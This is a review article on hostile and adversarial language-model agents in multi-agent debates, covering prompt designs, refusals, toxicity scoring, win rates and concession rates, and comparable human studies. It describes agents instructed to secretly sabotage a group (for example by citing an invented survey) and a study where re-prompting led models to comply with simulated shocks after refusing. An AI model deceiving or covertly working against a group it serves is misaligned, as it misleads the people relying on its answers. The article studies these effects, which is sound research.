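# Hostile and adversarial agents in discussions among language models: effects on the outcome, and defences

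## How language-model agents discuss, and how one of them is made hostile

In a multi-agent discussion, or multi-agent debate, several language-model agents exchange messages about a question before settling on an answer. A language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. Researchers turn one into an agent by giving it a role in written instructions and letting it exchange messages with other agents. Often a single model plays all the roles, with separate instructions for each. Most experiments assume that every agent cooperates. In a smaller body of work, researchers instruct one agent to be insulting or to secretly work against the group, then measure how the discussion changes.

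People run such groups for different purposes. Engineers hope for better answers, since models that read one another's reasoning may catch one another's mistakes. Results are mixed, and Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reviews several comparisons in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or a vote over repeated independent answers. Social scientists use agents as stand-ins for people because simulated arguments are cheap and harm no one. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, estimate that one discussion costs $9.31 with human participants and about half a cent with small open models, though they treat the simulations as pilots for human experiments. Other groups produce a joint decision or document. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 sessions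 in which six or seven characters debated a constitution for AI agents and voted on it clause by clause.

In all of these, one bad participant can reach everyone else. Each agent reads the transcript, the full record of what the others have written, before writing its own message, so every agent that writes later also reads any insult or false claim from the first round.

### One discussion, step by step

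The two-agent debates in *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025) are a convenient worked example because the paper prints the prompts in full. The software draws a proposition at random from a pool of 64 contested ones, for instance that all museums should be free of charge. It sets up one agent for the proposition and one against, each with a one-sentence character description and a one-line claim. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, tells each agent its side, claim and character. It also gives a persuadability score from 0 to 1 for how readily the agent should change its mind. Mangold fixed this score at 0.5 throughout.

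Each side makes an opening statement. The software then picks one agent at random and shows it the transcript, and the agent must return either a new argument or the single word "convinced", which counts as a concession. The other agent then gets the same choice. After each exchange, a third agent reads the transcript and rules whether the two debaters now agree. This agent is needed because a debater may have effectively changed its mind without writing the required word. Mangold calls it the moderator, but "stopping judge" is more accurate because it never intervenes in the argument. Its rulings go into the transcript, however, so the debaters read at each turn that they still disagree. The debate ends when one agent concedes or the judge rules that the two agree, and the convergence time is the number of arguments exchanged by then.

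This design records only what the agents say to each other. Qian also records information that the agents don't share, using committees of two or three. Every member first answers the question independently. A routing program then decides who replies to which earlier contribution, for a fixed number of turns. At each turn, the member writes a reply, rates how far it agrees with the argument it is answering, and states its current answer to the question. Only the reply goes to the others. Qian can therefore compare the agreement that members voice during the discussion with their final answers.

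Discussions also need a rule for who speaks next, because agents seldom choose to stay silent. When Tsirmpas and colleagues gave them that option, the agents still commented 97.3% of the time. The researchers therefore give the next turn, with a probability of 40%, to whoever spoke just before the last speaker, so that two participants can keep arguing with each other. Otherwise, they pick the next speaker at random. Their agents see only the last three comments, whereas Mangold's see the whole discussion so far.

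The rule that turns a discussion into an outcome also varies. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes consensus rules from voting rules. Under consensus rules, the agents talk until enough of them share one solution, where "enough" can mean more than half, more than 66%, or all. Under voting rules, the agents choose among several solutions in a final ballot, in which they may cast one vote, rank the options, approve as many as they like, or spread up to 25 points among them. A single holdout can block the result when the rule requires unanimity, but in a simple vote it has one ballot plus any votes its arguments have won.

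The choice between consensus and voting matters more for weaker models. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate formats for legal reasoning, found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, and that voting did clearly better with models of about 8 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Small models under pressure to agree tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. Voting kept their analyses separate until the end, so one agent that was wrong, without having been told to do damage, could not derail the verdict during the discussion.

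### Manner, aim and stubbornness

An agent can be a bad participant because of its manner, its aim or its refusal to yield, and experiments often change more than one of these at once. Suppose a group is discussing whether the city museum should drop its entrance fee, and the evidence favours dropping it.

A hostile agent has instructions to be rude, contemptuous or inflammatory. It might write, "Anyone able to read a budget would know that free entry brings in more visitors," which is insulting but, on the assumed evidence, correct. An adversarial agent has a hidden aim opposed to the group's, such as getting a wrong answer accepted. It may be polite, as in this message citing a survey that does not exist: "Thank you both, that helps; sadly, the museum's own survey shows that free entry drives visitors away." A stubborn agent does not change its position: "I have read your figures, and my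 answer is still no." It need not be rude or have a hidden aim, and an ordinary agent with no instruction to be hostile or to sabotage anything may also be stubborn.

The word "hostile" doesn't reliably indicate whether an experiment tested an agent's manner, its aim or both. Qian's hostile agent is instructed to stress-test the other side's position, which is closer to tough questioning than to abuse. Tsirmpas and colleagues modelled their "trolls" on people who post provocative, inflammatory or misleading material to disrupt a conversation, so the trolls are hostile in both manner and aim. If a discussion with a troll goes wrong, the result alone doesn't show whether the insults or the misinformation did the harm. Ricaud and Galushko added an opposition character, the "Hegemon", to half of their designs. The Hegemon is defined mainly by its aim, and it was almost the only dissenter on the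 provisions that nearly every assembly adopted.

### The added instruction

Mangold's hostile agent has one line in its prompt that its opponent doesn't. The prompts are otherwise identical, including the persuadability score and the request to find the next convincing argument. The line goes to one of the two agents at random, regardless of which side it is arguing, and the other stays neutral.

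The line comes in three strengths. In the mild version, the agent is told to be passive-aggressive, sarcastic and smug, to belittle others indirectly and to hint at its own superiority. In the moderate version, it is told to be condescending and rude, to dismiss arguments as idiotic or irrelevant, and to cast doubt on its opponent's intelligence or logic. In the heavy version, it is told to be cruel and openly aggressive, with insults, inflammatory language and contempt.

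The hostile agent's instructions make it stubborn as well as rude. An agent told to dismiss the other side's arguments has less reason to write "convinced", whatever its persuadability score. That alone could prolong a debate and leave the opponent to concede, and debates with a hostile agent did run longer. Mangold acknowledges that the study groups toxicity with general incivility, and asks future work to separate plain rudeness from obstruction and filibustering. A cleaner design would vary rudeness and stubbornness independently, by including a rude agent that yields easily and a polite one that does not.

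Tsirmpas and colleagues made agents hostile by giving them a short troll prompt and starting the discussion with comments from real online arguments that had escalated. They judged retraining a model to be too costly and too likely to introduce new biases. Each participant had a 30% chance of becoming a troll, and nobody told the others who the trolls were. The prompt was enough to make the trolls toxic, but the ordinary agents largely ignored them until they too had instructions to react.

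### When the instruction fails

Developers train most language models to avoid abusive text, so a model may refuse to play a hostile agent. In Mangold's experiment, refusals became more likely as the level of hostility rose. The control condition produced 162 completed debates, the mild level 158 and the moderate level 160, but the heavy level produced too few to analyse and Mangold dropped it. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) identifies the model as Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and repeats the experiment with two smaller models, which refused far less often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, completed 989 heavy debates, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model completed 1,000.

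Refusals remove some debates more often than others. Suppose a model refuses each hostile message with probability *r*, and any refusal makes the debate unusable. A debate that needs *k* hostile messages then survives with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. If *r* is 5%, a debate with five hostile messages survives 77% of the time, and one with ten survives 60%. Longer debates would be lost more often, so the average length of the surviving debates would understate the true average. Topics on which the model is especially cautious would also be underrepresented. At the mild and moderate levels, the losses look too small to matter much. At the heavy level, the few surviving Llama debates would have been a poor sample, so leaving them out was reasonable. As a result, the original 2025 result covers sarcasm and belittling but not open insult.

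High completion counts can also mislead, because software can hide a refusal. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026), an authority figure pressed 11 open models, including GPT-OSS 120B and the same Mistral model, to give simulated shocks. The models had to answer in a fixed format, which they tended to break when they refused. The software then discarded the reply as invalid and asked again, and the models sometimes complied on the second attempt. Mangold's debaters also had to answer in a fixed format, so if the software there handled malformed replies in the same way, the model could have refused during some of the 1,000 completed debates. The three models in the debate experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their results do not show how often a current model would refuse.

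A model may also accept the role and play it badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of leading models to portray 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language-model judge deducted points wherever the performance clashed with the character. Average fidelity fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The models had the most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often portrayed crude aggression instead.

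That substitution also makes it harder to separate an agent's manner from its aim. A researcher may write a prompt for a subtle saboteur and get an openly rude agent instead. Rudeness seems easier to produce than a hostile aim, at least by prompting, so an experiment on secret opposition needs evidence that the agent was actually opposing the others. Some adversarial agents stop opposing and become agreeable as the discussion goes on.

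### Checking that the agent was hostile

The usual check for hostility is a toxicity score. A classifier, a separate model trained to rate text, gives each message a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Tsirmpas and colleagues scored their discussions with the Perspective API, a free rating service, and compared trolls with everyone else. Of the six models they tried, only the 8-billion-parameter Llama clearly grew more toxic during a discussion, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed unable to produce toxic speech. Without the scores, a calm discussion among Qwen agents could have been mistaken for evidence that trolls have little effect on groups.

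Scores are most informative when compared with a matched control. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) ran each simulated Reddit thread twice, once with a toxic prompt for one agent and once with a neutral prompt. Both runs started from the same human post and random seed (the number that fixes the program's chance choices), so a difference between them can be attributed to the prompt. Opening posts that already scored above 0.5 were excluded. The study used 200 posts and seven patterns of who replies to whom, which gave 1,400 pairs of runs.

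Mangold reported no toxicity scores, and Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold leave the study of how toxicity shows in their transcripts to future work. In both papers, "mild" and "heavy" therefore describe what the agent was told to do, and nobody has measured how much the resulting messages differed. Scoring the messages would help, although a sarcastic message without any rude words may get a low score, so the scores could understate how hostile the mild messages are. A blind judge like the one Qian used could supplement the scores by rating contempt. Qian's judge, from an outside model family, rated how far each reply agreed with the argument it answered, without seeing the tone instruction or the agent's own rating, and matched the agent's rating in 82% to 92% of cases.

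### The guard-and-prisoner study

An earlier experiment directly tested how far an assigned personality controls an agent's tone. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) borrowed the setting of the Stanford Prison Experiment, a controversial 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. One agent was a guard told to keep order, and the other was a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The prompts made the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, or left an agent's personality blank. The researchers also varied whether the agents were told that they were part of a study and that the conversation might turn toxic. In each conversation, the guard wrote ten messages and the prisoner nine.

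This gave 200 scenarios across five open models. Ten runs of each scenario produced 2,000 conversations and 38,000 messages. Conversations broke down in 72.75% of runs with Mixtral and 90.5% with Mistral, typically because the agents swapped roles. The team excluded both models, which left 1,200 conversations.

The researchers counted a message as toxic when the classifier ToxiGen-RoBERTa scored it above 0.5, and they checked the pattern with OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates harassment and violence. The guard's personality had the largest effect. Compared with a blank guard, an abusive one raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. A rebellious prisoner added about 10 points. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference. Some toxicity appeared even when both personalities were blank, so the roles of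 guard and prisoner were enough to produce it.

Abusive guards also gave way less: the odds that a prisoner who tried would get what it asked for were about three quarters lower than with blank personalities. An instruction about manner thus changed how readily an agent yielded, as one might suspect also happened at Mangold's moderate level.

The team found little sign that toxicity in one agent's message predicted toxicity in the other's next one, but with only nine or ten messages a side, the test had little statistical power. The setting also differs from a group discussion because the two agents are unequal and have no joint answer to reach. The study does show that a few words of personality in a prompt can set the tone of a whole conversation.

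The same team later enlarged the study in *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025), adding OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a total of 2,400 conversations. They analysed 1,600 of these and again found that the guard's persona substantially affected anti-social behaviour. A 2026 article, also titled *I Want to Break Free!*, from FBK, the research institute where several of the team work, reports that the effects on toxicity were still 25% and 12%, and that an abusive guard cut the prisoner's chances of success by 91%.

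No one seems to have independently replicated the prison study yet. Pihlakas and Dagohoy discuss it but did not test whether power makes models abusive. The nearest outside support comes from *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulated a technology forum and varied its settings. Neutral wording in the agents' personas changed toxicity more than any other variation tested, while changing the randomness of the model's word choice had only a weak effect.

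## Longer debates and more wins: one hostile agent against one ordinary agent

Mangold found that debates between one hostile agent and one ordinary agent take longer to end than civil ones. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold confirmed this with two more models and also found that the hostile agent usually won. The published averages suggest that it wins because it seldom concedes, rather than because abuse persuades.

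### The debates

Both studies are Monte Carlo simulations. The software repeats Mangold's two-agent debate many times, with a new random draw each time, and the researchers study the spread of results. The propositions range from banning beauty contests to expanding NATO, and most have no agreed answer. A win therefore means only that the other agent came to agree, whether or not the winner had the better case.

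Both agents are ordinary in the civil debates, which serve as a control. In the other debates, one randomly chosen agent receives the hostile instruction. Some propositions are easier to defend than others, and random assignment spreads the easier sides evenly between hostile and ordinary agents. The first speaker is also chosen at random, so the advantage of speaking first should not favour either agent.

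Mangold ran simulations with Llama for three weeks, and Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold then used the same propositions and characters with GPT-OSS and Mistral. They say their Llama results come directly from the first study, but they list about 70 more Llama debates in each condition, such as 232 civil debates instead of 162, and do not explain why. The difference hardly matters for the findings, since the average civil debate lasts 9.45 arguments in one paper and 9.40 in the other.

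### How much longer the debates last

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold report these convergence times, counted in arguments:

| Model | Hostility | Debates | Mean convergence time | Variance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (405B) | None | 232 | 9.45 | 7.48 | – |
| | Mild | 228 | 11.48 | 8.31 | 22% |
| | Moderate | 231 | 11.82 | 9.02 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | None | 998 | 7.69 | 4.40 | – |
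| | Mild | 1,000 | 10.91 | 18.31 | 42% |
| | Moderate | 999 | 12.53 | 42.18 | 63% |
| | Heavy | 989 | 13.37 | 45.37 | 74% |
| Mistral (24B) | None | 1,000 | 8.28 | 9.00 | – |
| | Mild | 1,000 | 15.12 | 74.08 | 83% |
| | Moderate | 1,000 | 13.12 | 47.85 | 58% |
| | Heavy | 1,000 | 20.11 | 259.67 | 143% |

Debates with a hostile agent were longer at every level of hostility and with every model. The largest increases were 25% for Llama, 74% for GPT-OSS and 143% for Mistral. The paper's text attributes Llama's 25% to heavy hostility, but it comes from the moderate level, because Llama refused too many of the heavy debates. With Mistral, however, the moderate instruction lengthened debates less than the mild one.

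A percentage does not show how large the delay is compared with the ordinary variation between debates. Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. For Llama at the moderate level, the steps are:

- Difference: 11.82 − 9.45 = 2.37 arguments
- Spread: √((7.48 + 9.02) / 2) = √8.25 ≈ 2.87 arguments
- Effect size: *d* = 2.37 / 2.87 ≈ 0.83

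By convention, a value above 0.8 is large. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen debate with a hostile agent would outlast a randomly chosen civil one about 72% of the time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is √(7.48/232 + 9.02/231), or 0.27 arguments, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.9 arguments. The true interval is probably a little wider, because this formula treats the debates as independent, but many share a proposition.

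The same steps give an effect size of 1.14 for GPT-OSS and 1.02 for Mistral under heavy hostility. Mistral's percentage increase is almost twice that of GPT-OSS, but its effect size is slightly smaller because its debates also became far more variable.

A minority of very long debates accounts for much of Mistral's 143% increase in average length. Under heavy hostility, the standard deviation of debate length (the square root of the variance) rose from 3 arguments to about 16, while the average was only 20. No debate can be shorter than a few arguments, so some must have run very long, and most were probably shorter than the average. The paper's histograms stop at 23 arguments, the length of the longest Llama debate, so they leave out the long Mistral debates that matter most here. A median would have been useful. Llama's spread barely changed, so its 25% increase is a better guide to a typical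 debate.

### Who wins

With Llama, the hostile agent won 61% of its debates when arguing for the proposition and 60% when arguing against it. The figures were 64% and 61% for GPT-OSS, and 74% and 75% for Mistral. Averaged over the two sides, the win rates are about 61%, 63% and 75%. If the hostile instruction made no difference, random assignment would give 50%. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that toxic behaviour confers "a significant persuasive advantage".

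They also suggest that extreme abuse may backfire, based on a breakdown of the GPT-OSS debates by hostility level. But the breakdown counts wins by side of the motion, and the hostile agent could be on either side, so it doesn't show whether hostile agents won less often as the abuse increased. The side arguing for the proposition won 57% of mild debates, 45% of moderate ones and 44% of heavy ones, while the opposing side's share rose from 43% to 56%. The breakdown also includes the civil debates, where neither agent was hostile and the proposing side won 54%.

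These figures cannot show whether the hostile agent did better or worse as the abuse grew. The authors could find out by counting its wins at each level in the transcripts they already have. The shift between the sides is statistically significant but unexplained. The mix of propositions may have differed between the levels, or the hostile agent may have argued one side more often, but the paper gives neither count.

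### Persuasion or refusal to yield

A hostile agent might win more often because its abuse makes the ordinary agent concede sooner, or because it concedes less itself and waits for the ordinary agent to give in. The first would shorten debates if nothing else changed. The second would lengthen them, and the debates did get longer. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold nevertheless state in their introduction that toxic agents need significantly fewer rounds to convince their opponents, which none of their results supports.

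The averages also allow a rough estimate of how readily each agent concedes, although neither paper includes this calculation. If the hostile agent wins a share *W* of its debates, and these last *L* arguments on average, the ordinary agent concedes *W* times per debate, or *W*/*L* times per argument, and the hostile agent concedes (1 − *W*)/*L* times per argument. In a civil debate, each agent should lose half the time, so its rate is 0.5/*L*.

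The paper gives the hostile agent's win rate only for all levels of hostility combined, so *L* must also be an average over the levels. For Llama, *L* is (11.48 + 11.82)/2 = 11.65 arguments. The ordinary agent's rate is then 0.607/11.65, or 0.052.

| Model | Mean length with a hostile agent | Either agent in a civil debate | Ordinary agent facing a hostile one | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
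| Llama | 11.65 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| GPT-OSS | 12.27 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| Mistral | 16.12 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.016 |

The last three columns give concessions per argument. With Llama, the ordinary agent conceded at almost the same rate whether or not its opponent was abusive. With GPT-OSS and Mistral, it conceded over a fifth less often when it faced abuse. The hostile agent's rate fell much further, by 36% for Llama, 53% for GPT-OSS and 74% for Mistral. On these figures, the instruction to be hostile made the agent that received it much harder to persuade, but did not make its opponent any easier to persuade.

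If the ordinary agent had kept conceding at its rate from the civil debates throughout the longer ones, the hostile agent would have had a win rate of 0.62 with Llama (11.65 arguments at 0.053 concessions each), almost exactly what the study found. The same calculation gives 0.80 for GPT-OSS and 0.97 for Mistral, far above the actual 0.63 and 0.75. With those two models, the ordinary agents seem to have conceded less readily as well.

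Language models could plausibly dig in this way. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models revised their confidence in a statement after reading another agent's view, and found that they sometimes moved away from that view. Dhayalkar was not studying hostility, however, so the result does not show whether insults cause such a reaction.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

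The calculation assumes that a civil debater wins half the time. This is safe on average if every debate has exactly one winner, because the two civil agents have the same instructions apart from their side and character. Pooling the hostility levels is riskier, since the hostile agent might win much more often at one level than at another. The result for Mistral's heavy debates holds at any win rate, because even if the hostile agent had won them all, the ordinary agent would have conceded 1/20.11 = 0.050 times per argument, below its rate of 0.060 in civil debates.

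The debate lengths may include the two opening statements, during which neither agent can concede. Subtracting two arguments from each average length makes the contrast slightly larger. For Llama, the ordinary agent's concession rate is then 0.063 when it faces a hostile agent and 0.067 in civil debates. The corresponding rates are 0.061 and 0.088 for GPT-OSS, and 0.053 and 0.080 for Mistral.

Llama's sample is smaller. Its hostile agents took part in 459 debates, so the win rate of 0.61 has a margin of error of about 0.045 either way. The ordinary agent's rate could plausibly lie between 0.048 and 0.056, a range too wide to detect a small change. The similarity between 0.052 and 0.053 is therefore partly luck.

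The stopping judge is a more serious complication, because it ends some debates before either agent writes "convinced". The calculation counts these endings as concessions by the losing side. The judge might also take longer to detect agreement when one agent is still rude, which would prolong the debate even if neither agent had become more stubborn. Neither paper reports how many debates the judge ended.

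Concession rates may also change during a debate, and earlier findings differ on the direction. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models over three rounds of persuasion and found that the first round had the most effect. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people arguing with a language model made about three times as many explicit concessions in later rounds as in the first.

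In Mangold's debates, the chance that an argument brings a concession appears to rise as the debate goes on. If that chance were constant, the lengths of civil Llama debates would have a standard deviation of about nine arguments. The actual figure is 2.7, so few debates end early and most end within a narrow range. An ordinary agent that behaved as it does in civil debates would spend more of a longer debate in the late stage, where concessions are common, and so should concede more per argument. Its rate of concession did not rise with any of the three models. This strengthens the case that abuse does not persuade the ordinary agent, provided that the late stage of a hostile debate resembles that of a civil one.

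In any case, an agent can concede without being persuaded. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents exam questions on which they disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without any information about the others' answers, they still changed 37% of their own. Mangold's debaters similarly choose at every turn whether to argue further or concede. An agent that sometimes concedes for no particular reason will eventually lose to one that almost never does, however weak its opponent's arguments are.

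The calculation also doesn't show why the hostile agent concedes less. The instruction may make it dismiss good arguments, or its opponent may make fewer of them. Mangold observed that hostile agents drew their opponents into "defensive loops", in which the ordinary agent restated its points, calmed things down or cleared up misunderstandings. An agent that spends its turns this way gives its opponent less reason to concede. If this is why the hostile agent concedes less, its manner would contribute to the delay after all.

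### Stubbornness without hostility

Neither study includes a polite but stubborn agent, which would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could easily create one in the software by lowering an agent's persuadability score and leaving out the hostile line. If polite, stubborn agents prolonged debates as much as hostile ones and won as often, the insults would be adding nothing. Mangold plans to vary persuadability in future work.

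There is some evidence that stubbornness alone can produce the same pattern of wins and delays. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), each agent held a number and tried to agree on a common one. The prompts made the agents stubborn or suggestible, but not rude. When a stubborn agent met a suggestible one, the stubborn agent hardly changed its number and the other gradually moved to it. Two stubborn agents had difficulty agreeing at all. However, agents that exchange numbers have fewer ways to persuade one another than agents that debate the ethics of gambling.

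*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) supports the point about delay. In its game, agents tried to settle on one colour across a network, and a move counted as stubborn when an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with more stubborn moves per round were less likely to reach consensus (correlation −0.44). Part of that correlation follows from the definition, because agents that all choose the same colour cannot be making stubborn moves. The correlation also doesn't show how much stubborn moves contributed to the failures to agree.

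Qian provides more direct evidence that a hostile instruction affects the speaker's own willingness to agree. Committee members strongly agreed with the argument they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, but in only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. The other replies under hostile instructions varied with the models. In two-member committees that used a single model, 71% of replies leaned towards agreement and only 12% towards disagreement. In committees that mixed model families, 44% leaned towards disagreement.

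Agreement fell partly because Qian's agents were following their instruction to stress-test the other side's position. The same is probably true of Mangold's agents. Differences in how literally models follow such an instruction could also explain why the effect on debate length varies so much between them.

Experiments with people have held stubbornness constant. The Jury Expert's *Expressing anger increases male jurors influence but decreases female jurors influence* (2016) describes a mock-jury study by Jessica Salerno and colleagues. Students read evidence from a real murder trial and then discussed it online, supposedly with five other jurors, whose comments were in fact scripted. Through seven rounds, four of these jurors always agreed with the student and one holdout always disagreed. From the second round on, some students saw the holdout's arguments with expressions of anger added,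 and others saw the same arguments with fear or no emotion. The holdout never gave way in any version, so differences in the students' confidence could come only from the emotion and from who seemed to be expressing it.

A holdout who showed no anger did not affect the students' confidence in their verdicts. An angry holdout made them less confident if the username was a man's and more confident if it was a woman's. *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (2019) reports later experiments with a similar design, in which anger reduced the influence of women but not of men, and of Black holdouts but not of white ones.

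Anger alone can thus increase, reduce or have no effect on a person's influence, depending on who expresses it. Anger is milder than the contempt in Mangold's prompts, and the students rated their confidence instead of deciding when to give in. Agent experiments could use a similar design, giving an ordinary agent the same sequence of arguments in polite and insulting versions, from an opponent that never concedes, and comparing how soon the agent gives in.

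### Does model size matter?

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold report that the delay is greater for smaller models, and suggest that larger models may withstand toxic behaviour better. The largest increases follow that order, from 25% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama to 143% for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral. They call for further investigation, and there are several reasons for caution.

The three models come from three companies with different training data and methods, so any of these differences could be responsible. Separating the effect of size from that of training requires several sizes of one model family. Dhayalkar included four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to avoid mistaking a difference in training data for a difference in capability.

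The comparison also sets Llama's moderate debates against the other two models' heavy ones. At the moderate level, which all three completed, the order of the two smaller models reverses. GPT-OSS's debates lengthened by 63% and Mistral's by 58%, an increase of 4.84 arguments in each case. The mild level is the only one where all three models faced the same instruction and the results followed the full order of model size.

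Size here can mean either a model's total parameters or the number it uses for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. Llama 405B and Mistral 24B use all of theirs. GPT-OSS is therefore the smallest of the three by parameters used per token, and the ordering by size no longer holds.

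Larger models do not always resist persuasion better, either. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, subjected six models to repeated arguments for false answers and measured how often they avoided being misled. Qwen 2.5 scored 49% on average with 7 billion parameters and 33% with 72 billion. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 4% with 3 billion parameters and 22% with 70 billion. These scores measure resistance to false claims, not the length of a debate on a contested question.

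A more basic problem is that the same model plays both debaters. A long debate might mean that the model copes badly with abuse as the ordinary agent, or that it plays the hostile agent with more commitment. The concession rates suggest the second explanation, because the models differ most in how rarely the hostile agent concedes. Llama's delay may therefore be modest partly because it plays the hostile agent with less commitment, and not only because it copes well with abuse. Debates between different models would separate the two explanations, for example by putting a hostile Mistral agent against an ordinary Llama agent and then reversing the roles.

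### What the delay says about human workplaces

Mangold presents the extra arguments as a proxy for the time lost to incivility at work. If a toxic participant stretches a 30-minute meeting to 36 minutes, the organisation loses six minutes, and over a year such losses become substantial. Human experiments are difficult because researchers would have to expose people to abuse or instruct them to commit it, so a simulation that could estimate the lost time would be valuable.

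However, the estimate varies widely between simulations. The 36 minutes correspond to a 20% increase, roughly Llama's result with a mildly hostile agent. With Mistral and heavy hostility, the same meeting would last 73 minutes. The studies do not establish which model or wording of the instruction best matches an unpleasant colleague. Mangold acknowledges that the size of the effect depends strongly on how the prompt defines toxicity, and that the models may not capture human emotional resilience.

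Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold add that their agents lack emotional investment, social identity and lived experience. Each debate also involves only two participants of equal status, whereas much workplace incivility happens in groups or between a manager and a subordinate.

The stopping rule is another obstacle, because Mangold's agents must continue until they agree. People at work can postpone a decision, leave the room or let the manager decide, and many meetings end because time runs out. A rude colleague could make such a meeting shorter if the others stop talking so they can leave. To find the harm, someone would then have to measure the quality of the decision or what the silent members knew but did not mention.

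In *The bad apple spoils the bunch*, a laboratory experiment, Bradley (2008) placed a trained confederate in teams of participants to behave either disagreeably or not. Bradley also varied how far the members depended on one another for information, goals and rewards. The disagreeable teammate worsened the team's mood, which led to defensive behaviour, poorer teamwork and poorer performance. The stress response, measured by the hormone cortisol in saliva, depended on both the teammate's behaviour and the team's interdependence. Contrary to Bradley's prediction, the more interdependent teams worked together better despite their higher cortisol levels.

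Bradley's results support the general claim that one disruptive person can harm a group. They do not support a specific number of extra arguments, because the disruption lowered the quality of the work by worsening mood and increasing defensiveness. Mangold's simulation does not measure any of these, and its debates seem to take longer largely because the hostile agent is itself reluctant to concede.

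Not every study of people finds that hostility affects how a group deliberates. In *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams*, Riskin, Riskin and colleagues (2022) re-examined videos of 24 neonatal intensive care teams, each with a physician and two nurses, treating a simulated emergency. An outside expert, whose comments were prerecorded, was mildly rude to some teams and neutral to the others. Three paediatricians rated how far each team leaned towards excessive conformity or unresolved disagreement, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the two groups.

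The study had only 24 teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the rude expert was not a member of the team. Riskin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which rudeness reduced information sharing and worsened the performance of medical teams. Rudeness may therefore harm a team's work without making its discussion more divided, and a count of arguments would not detect that harm.

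## What the other agents write back, and how a hostile tone spreads

An ordinary agent can answer an insult by defending its claims, insulting its opponent back or trying to calm things down. Debate lengths and win rates don't show which of these it does. Studies of the messages themselves suggest that language models mostly answer attacks with reasons, but that a discussion still becomes harsher after a hostile message.

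### Answering a character attack

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) compares how people and five models answer personal attacks. The researchers took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the target replied. They had the models answer the same attacks and sorted every answer into one of three types.

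Suppose an agent cites attendance figures in favour of free museum entry, and its opponent says, "You have never run a museum, so nobody should listen to you." The agent could reply in these ways:

- **Rebuttal:** it disputes the accusation with evidence. "I ran one for ten years."
- **Undercutter:** it denies that the accusation has any bearing on the claim. "The figures are the same whoever reads them out."
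- **Counterattack:** it attacks the opponent's character in return. "You were caught inventing figures last year."

A counterattack leaves the accusation unanswered, but it can still work. In the model of debate that Gajewska and colleagues use, listeners accept an argument only if it stands up logically and the speaker is credible:

acceptance = logical standing × credibility (each either 0 or 1)

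A successful character attack reduces the target's credibility to zero, so the target's arguments fail however good they are. A counterattack does the same to the attacker, so the original accusation fails too.

The researchers tested each model as a generic debater and in the role of the candidate, with background from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of answers of each type:

| Respondent | Role | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
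|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | – | 59 | 9 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Generic | 61 | 27 | 12 |
| | Candidate | 75 | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Generic | 57 | 19 | 24 |
| | Candidate | 64 | 10 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Generic | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| | Candidate | 91 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Generic | 75 | 12 | 13 |
| | Candidate | 77 | 9 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 | Generic | 72 | 5 | 23 |
| | Candidate | 71 | 4 | 25 |
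| Average of the models | Generic | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| | Candidate | 76 | 7 | 17 |

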